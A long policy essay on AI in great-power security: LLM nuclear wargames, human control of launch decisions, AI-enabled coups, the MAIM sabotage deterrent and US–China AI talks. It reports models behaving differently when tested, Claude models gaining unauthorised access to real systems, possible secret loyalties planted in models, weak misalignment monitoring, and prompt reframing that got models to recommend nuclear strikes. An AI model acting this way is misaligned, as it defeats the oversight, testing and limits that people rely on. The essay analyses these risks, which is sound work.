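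However, speed matters only when delay is harmful, as it is when defending against malware or an incoming missile. It matters much less for nuclear retaliation if a country has submarines that would survive a first strike, because its leaders could take hours to find out what had happened. A government worried about its deterrent can therefore hide its weapons better instead of deciding faster. The pressure to automate nuclear decisions would be greatest in a country that had lost confidence in its ability to retaliate, even if for bad reasons.

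### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

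The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones can destroy cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because accidents simulated by the program raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

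GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more readily when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, when its opponent was expecting a conventional attack. A government that had tested the model only without deadlines would have underestimated how readily it would use nuclear weapons.

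The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a small gesture to surrender, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

These figures are poor estimates of what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. The models were playing a game that somebody had to win, with no lives at stake. No people played the same game, so it isn't clear that humans would have been more careful. The scenarios differed in both story and deadline, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The models tested are also older than today's best.

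In a 2024 study that Payne summarises, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to both national security experts and language models. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) directly tested the effect of a prompt's wording. Nine models had to make the last move in a conflict between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game with no possibility of retaliation, which made nuclear use unusually attractive. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The researchers then changed only the language of the prompt, and they suggest using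 Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike.

This sensitivity is more worrying for a government than any single escalation rate, because nobody can know in advance how the next crisis will be described to the AI or who will describe it. An adversary might also try to influence the description.

### Who can launch nuclear weapons

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov used knowledge that was not part of the warning system. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

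Two years later, the Soviet Union automated part of its retaliation with a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand". Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without any people, so Perimeter is a weaker precedent for full automation than its nickname suggests.

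The Soviet retaliation system may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. But the Soviets kept it secret, so it couldn't deter anyone.

The nuclear powers have since made very different statements about human control.

| Country | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | Promised in 2022 to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
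| Britain and France | Made a similar promise jointly with the United States in 2022 |
| China | Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Had made no comparable pledge by early 2025 |
| India and Pakistan | Leave the decision to bodies headed by their prime ministers, under doctrines that predate the debate about AI |
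| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Passed a law in 2022 that orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system |

The North Korean law may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine. Still, it fits Rendall and colleagues' warning that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

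The American, British and French promises cover the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. The statement by Xi and Biden covers only the decision, and Trump has since reached his own understanding with Xi on military AI. The Xi–Biden wording would allow a president six minutes to approve a strike that an AI recommended from evidence nobody had time to check, because a person would still have made the decision. No country lets its rivals inspect its nuclear command systems, so outsiders can't confirm that anyone is keeping even this narrower promise. The promise itself is probably a weaker guarantee than the fact that a country with a secure second strike gains little by breaking it.

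### What testing can't yet show

Before an army adopts a new fuse, it tests thousands of them. If none fails in n independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 30,000 clean tests are enough to show a rate below one in 10,000. This inference works because a fuse behaves the same way in a test as in a war. According to Rendall and colleagues, frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even a million clean tests might show only that the system behaves well in tests. METR (2026) warned in March that this problem might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of one of its own models.

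A military AI that had trained on thousands of simulated wars might also treat a real one as an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic missed one of the four in its first search, of about 141,000 records, and found no others as serious in a later search of about 481 million.

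Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made one of the most detailed attempts so far to show that a company's models were safe. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch many of the harmful things they might do. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" previously, as the independent commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

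METR published its assessment of that argument in October as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

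Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic should worry a government more than their criticism. If a model is safe because it is weak, that reassurance will no longer hold as models improve, and governments will want to delegate their hardest decisions to the strongest models they can get.

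Losing control of such a system would also be an international problem. If a military AI attacked another country on its own, that country's leaders would have to guess whether somebody had ordered the attack. In Payne's games, only the player whose move had gone wrong knew it was an accident, and other countries might not believe a real government that blamed its computer. Switching the system off could also be dangerous if the country using it relied on it for air defence and a rival was watching. Rendall and colleagues add that a misaligned superintelligence might copy itself abroad and offer its help to a government that had little to lose.

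Some kinds of delegation may still be justified. People panic, tire and misjudge each other, and Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make some decisions more rationally. An AI that blocks suspicious logins makes thousands of small decisions, and its operators can see and undo its mistakes. A decision to start a war comes perhaps once in a generation, with no chance to learn from errors. Governments therefore have good reason to automate decisions like blocking logins much sooner than decisions about war.

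### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many soldiers held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It credited the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to the passive behaviour of soldiers and police.

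Constitutions depend on people like those soldiers. A president who wants to break the law needs many others to pass on the orders, carry them out and keep quiet. If an illegal plan needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If 100 copies of the same AI model do the work instead, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance may be only 5%. Officials influence each other, so their choices aren't fully independent, but they differ far more than copies of a model do.

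Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought warns in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power as never before. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI personally loyal to that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model before the government adopts it. A few people could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful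 systems.

People in the industry have had similar worries for years. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk against a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

In a 2024 essay, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh connected the problem of controlling superintelligence with the republican tradition of limiting power. According to Rendall and colleagues, they wrote that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. *The Enlightened Absolutists* traces the republican tradition back to the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman constitution was stable because consuls, senate and assemblies could each check the others. These checks work only if no branch of government can overpower the rest. A president with sole command of a superintelligence could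 ignore a court order, because the court would have nobody to enforce it.

One objection is that such a monopoly is unlikely. Several American companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter with a lead of a few months would face opponents whose AI was nearly as good. Overwhelming force also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan. These points make a sudden takeover by one person less likely, but they are less reassuring if the government has already automated its army, police and administration, because whoever controlled those systems would need far less cooperation from the population. Nuclear weapons may protect a country from a foreign rival with superintelligence, but they don't give parliaments and courts a way to deter their own government.

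A better objection is that AI could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. If developers could train a model to reject clearly unlawful orders, every copy would reject them, and the threat of prison would have no effect. But someone could secretly retrain the model and remove the refusal from every copy at once. Governments may also be reluctant to buy AI that refuses orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The safeguard would therefore need a rule that no person or agency can change the model alone.

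Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, argue that AI could push a country towards despotism if it strengthens surveillance and control, or leave the state without authority if private groups gain more from AI than the government does. A state that keeps people involved in every decision while companies and criminals automate theirs could lose authority to them.

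Authoritarian states also face the danger of a seizure of power. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take over the country and failed, partly because elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. China's leaders also depend on commanders to obey their orders. AI could free a Chinese leader from that dependence, but it could do the same for a rival inside the Party, so senior officials in Beijing have their own reasons to want limits on who commands the AI.

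## Deterring a rival's bid for superintelligence

Even if the United States and China each had firm limits on who commands its AI, both would still fear what the other could do with a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to live with that fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang then ran Scale AI, and his "AI War" advertisement had appeared only weeks earlier. The paper warns that a country trying to win the race for superintelligence outright should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

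"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out a plan with three parts. Deterrence would keep the great powers from bidding for dominance. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Competitiveness would stop the United States from falling behind, for example by making more chips at home. Most of the debate has been about deterrence.

### How the threat should work

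The proposed deterrent is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken American laboratories and is close to AI that could improve itself. China could dominate the United States if it kept control of that AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Washington would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if it trusted China's intentions, and Beijing would have the same reason to stop an American one.

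Each government would watch the other's chips, data centres and leading scientists. It would look above all for what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. If it saw one coming, it would warn its rival and then sabotage the project. Its first steps would be covert, but it could move up to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Starting with covert interference would give the rival a chance to stop and negotiate. If both governments expected this, neither would start a recursion.

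The authors think this situation already exists to some extent. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. To make the standoff safer, the authors want governments to discuss their red lines and likely responses in advance. They also want developers to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them heavily. Inspections would gradually replace spying.

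Leaving projects exposed to foreign spies is in tension with nonproliferation, because criminals may be able to get in too. A developer could aim for security that stops criminals but not a great power's intelligence service. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead tightening their security.

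### Striking before the weapon exists

Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack. Under MAIM, the response comes before the rival has the capability that everyone fears.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might produce superintelligence |
| Evidence | Launches that satellites and radar can detect | Signs of progress that analysts have to interpret |
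| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The means to sabotage the rival |
| Cost to the offender | Destruction of the country | Delay or loss of a project, and perhaps more |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential | None, if the aim is only to disable a project |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear attribution and near-certain retaliation, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They argue that a government may hold back for fear of sabotage even if it could not identify the saboteur, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

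The argument about attribution is right, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, whereas China and the United States do. Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Secure submarines let a government wait out an ambiguous alarm because it could still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

### Finding the line and seeing it crossed

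David Abecassis set out seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence development. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is.

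Abecassis doubts that an intelligence recursion qualifies, because AI takes over research gradually and a country can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic supports this objection, since it probably came largely from AI that still needed human help. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such assisted research from a recursion, but if AI took over the remaining tasks one at a time, no particular month would mark the change.

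Proponents of deterrence argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, a country gains little from making an attack on the grid slightly larger, while each improvement in AI brings it money and military strength. It therefore has a constant reason to test how far it can advance its AI before a rival responds.

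Even a clear line would be useless if nobody could tell when a rival had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example that American spies could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Spies who count chips could also miss a real bid that depends on a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites that shock, along with Sputnik, as a warning against assuming that great powers will recognise the critical threshold.

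False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival starts a secret bid in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real bids, and would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm would then be correct only 27% of the time:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

A leader might be sure that sabotage would work and think that domination by the rival would be four times as bad as the consequences of sabotage. Such a leader would attack even if nearly three in four such attacks hit projects that were not bids for dominance.

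The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs to see a violation before it can threaten to punish it, and needs the threat to get permission to inspect. Ordinary spying can detect violations without that permission, but it solves the problem only while it works well enough to make the early threats believable.

### What sabotage could achieve

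Most attacks would delay a project rather than end it, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from them. Destroying hardware would set a project back further, but an attacker would have to reach a large share of it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of its potential targets.

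A simple formula shows why that share matters. Suppose a project has R months of computing left, and an attack permanently disables a fraction a of its chips. If progress is proportional to the remaining computing power, the delay is:

D = R × a / (1 − a)

| Share of chips disabled | Delay to a project with six months left |
|---|---|
| 11% | About three weeks |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | 54 months |

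Repairs and spare chips would shorten these delays. An attack that disabled half the chips might cancel the American lead of four to nine months, but the attacker would have to repeat it once the owner had rebuilt. Abecassis saw a similar pattern in two series of war games about superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. In one version of Root's theoretical model of the race, each country chooses only once and both choose sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

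Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat would stop a determined country. A government that gives up its project loses it for certain, and a government that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, V the value of getting superintelligence first and X any further punishment. The government is better off racing if:

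(1 − s)V > sX

If X is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, X has to be at least a ninth of V, and if it works half the time, X has to be at least as large as V. When the prize is world dominance, that is an enormous punishment. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift from disabling projects to threatening the rival's wider economy or armed forces, which is far more dangerous.

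Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival races anyway. Protecting a project takes time and money, which slows it down. A rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk also reveals its intentions. They could add that the deterring country can reward stopping as well as punish continuing. The most valuable reward would be its own restraint, because a government gives up much less by stopping if its rival stops too.

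### Credibility and escalation

A threat of sabotage may be hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might not believe a real one.

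The need to repeat sabotage makes escalation more likely. If each attack carries an independent 3% risk of nuclear war, ten attacks carry a combined risk of about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A leader might accept the risk of a single attack that would permanently end a rival's bid, but MAIM may require a campaign lasting years.

Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence, since the country seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least give governments options short of war. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.

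Their point about the race is fair, because spies would look for ways into foreign laboratories even without a doctrine. But a government that had publicly promised to act against a recursion would lose credibility if it let one pass, so it might attack on evidence it would otherwise have ignored. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this balance could fail if each side expects to be attacked when it gets close to superintelligence, and so tries to attack first.

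Delaney is one of the few critics to put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each gives 15%, so the result depends heavily on guesses about leaders' psychology.

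Low-level sabotage seems much more likely than Delaney's full sequence. Cyberattacks between the powers are already common, and a government can deny them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless, though they think either might take the risk if an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. MAIM may therefore slow a bid for superintelligence, but neither side could count on it to prevent one.

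### Dispersed computing and AI researchers

Much of the case for MAIM depends on frontier AI needing a few huge data centres, which may change. If algorithms continue to become six times more efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 17,000 in a year and fewer than 3,000 in two. Larger projects would still have an advantage, but a dangerous one would be easier to hide.

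AI systems that do AI research may also be easier to disperse than the training of a new model. Training usually needs chips with very fast links between them, whereas copies of an AI researcher can work in separate buildings. From outside, a data centre running these copies might look like one that answers customers' questions. Their experiments would still need a lot of computing power, so a large effort to automate AI research would leave traces in chip purchases and electricity use. Those traces would show the amount of computing but not its purpose.

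The other difficulty is that a rival may advance too quickly for other states to respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while Abecassis and Arnold take seriously the possibility of a much faster jump. Suppose an intelligence agency needs three months to be confident of what it has seen and leaders need another month to act. In those four months, the rival would make what used to be eight months of progress if its pace had doubled, and more than three years of progress if its pace had increased tenfold.

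Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors and spies could detect either more easily, and states would have more time to respond to a violation. But a line that early would block medical and commercial uses of advanced AI, and the United States has already crossed any such line many times over.

A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it remains vulnerable. It also describes stealing a rival's model as a mild form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely than destruction to start a war, but it leaves two countries with the dangerous model instead of one, which makes loss of control more likely.

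### Mazarr's alternative

In February 2026 Michael Mazarr, who had helped write the RAND critique of MAIM, proposed a four-part plan called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects gradual progress, so he worries less about a sudden bid for dominance than about a series of smaller dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a system that escapes control. In the table below, the middle column follows his proposal and the last column gives what a rival could probably see.

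| Part | What each side would do | What the other could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint and reassurance | Promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and cooperate against shared dangers such as biological terrorism | Official doctrine and past conduct, but not hidden preparations for sabotage |
| Intelligence | Follow the other's progress and watch for misuse and loss of control | Very little |
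| Staying even | Invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind | Spending, chips and released models, but not the best internal ones |
| Resilience | Disperse and protect data centres, secure essential services, and practise working through disruption | Construction and exercises, but not everything inside protected sites |

Mazarr wrote the plan mainly as advice to the United States, and proposed that both countries promise not to attack. He acknowledges that neither could fully trust this promise, so he relies most on resilience. If an attack on American AI would fail and the United States could still retaliate, China would have little reason to try. His plan combines all three ways of averting an attack that Karl Mueller describes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues: making it fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in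 their AGI Rideout strategy, which aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr recommends dispersing and fortifying data centres to remove the temptation to strike first, but under MAIM the same steps look like preparation for a bid for dominance. If Washington followed his advice while Beijing believed in MAIM, the American precautions could provoke an attack instead of preventing one.

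Two parts of Mazarr's proposal also conflict. He wants each country to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but also to hide some of its own facilities. The two countries would also find it difficult to stay even, because neither can measure the gap well and each may try to get ahead to be safe. American chip controls are meant to keep China behind, so China could hardly feel secure in its position while they lasted.

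Events in 2026 give Mazarr some support. He predicted that serious incidents involving advanced AI might begin within months, and by August investigators were studying the attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Threatening a foreign government would not have prevented those attacks, because the problem was a loss of control. The acceleration at Anthropic is more worrying for his plan, which depends on progress staying gradual enough for both countries to adjust.

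Mazarr's plan makes false alarms much less dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to superintelligence would spend more on research and defence, and could correct the mistake later, whereas under MAIM it might already have attacked. But the plan does little about a breakthrough that nobody notices in time. If progress turned out to be sudden, a country that had followed Mazarr's advice would still have its protected networks and nuclear weapons, but it would have promised not to use the one measure that might have stopped its rival.

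## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and the international bodies around them

Mazarr's plan depends on promises between the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had promised to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to an American official, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these promises limits what either country may build.

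### The talks since 2024

US and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint text. The two countries' first and clearest agreement came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this affirmation, but neither explained what control requires or how to verify it.

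After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), both governments claimed to want stability, but in describing the summit Washington promoted a set of deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

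Trade negotiators then took over the subject. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that diplomats and science officials shaped the earlier round, and that the trade teams offer a steadier channel because they meet often. It predicted that the talks would cover export controls. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026).

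| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | What control requires |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | Proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security | The teams discussed AI | Who judges the threat |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" | What an incident is, and who reports it |
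| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Minimal guardrails, and people involved in military decisions (officials' remarks only) | AI should remain under human control | "Minimal", "involved" and "major" |

In New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the American proposal for alerts. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers the subject in one sentence.

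Trump wrote on the morning he received Xi at the White House that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The resulting dialogue and reporting channel are consistent with that, since neither requires anyone to slow AI development.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the American term covers all AI, but an official who took it literally might think the channel was only for superintelligence.

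The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is broader than the 2024 statement but less well documented. The account of it comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover an air-defence battery with seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the second might not. "Involved" is just as vague, since it would include an officer who approves an operation in the morning and lets drones choose their own targets all day.

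Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military AI. It reports that Xi wants AI to always remain under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by November 28 how the understanding would work. Beijing probably accepts the general idea, since it has published a similar commitment on nuclear weapons. But Washington would find it hard to hold China to wording that China has never published.

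Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI, though they hadn't discussed what that meant. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a separate declaration, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

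### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. After the New York talks, Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. On November 24, five days after the leaders had met, Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, was still describing the round as due.

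Officials may have held the second dialogue on AI quietly, or they may have counted the summit itself. China's commerce ministry had described the New York discussion, held during trade talks, as the first dialogue. By that standard, part of the leaders' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen could count as the second.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The only known topic for their meeting is trade, including tariff cuts and the current truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce will expire on January 10. Neither government seems to have announced an AI agenda, and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI is therefore more likely to come from the leaders' private meeting than from the G20.

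### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. In a speech on November 10, he also said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list either subject.

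Before one government can warn the other, a company has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. An official then has to decide the event is serious enough to report, and reach a counterpart who knows what to do. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or how the other side should respond.

Detecting and reporting an AI incident could take longer than the incident itself. Anthropic's initial search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four it eventually found. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese network operators have at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. If the company involved dared to report a problem, Beijing might therefore hear of it sooner than Washington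 would.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the negotiators still had to settle: common grades of risk, which events to report, a deadline, what information to share and some consequence for failing to report. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September. Wang adds that the main disagreement is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants equal treatment, so that the United States can't set the threshold alone.

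### The comparison with the nuclear hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow agreed to build in June 1963 because their messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. During the 1967 Middle East war, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

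The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement didn't oblige either government to report anything. The two governments first promised in 1971 to tell each other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The US–China AI channel has no equivalent of the 1971 agreement. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

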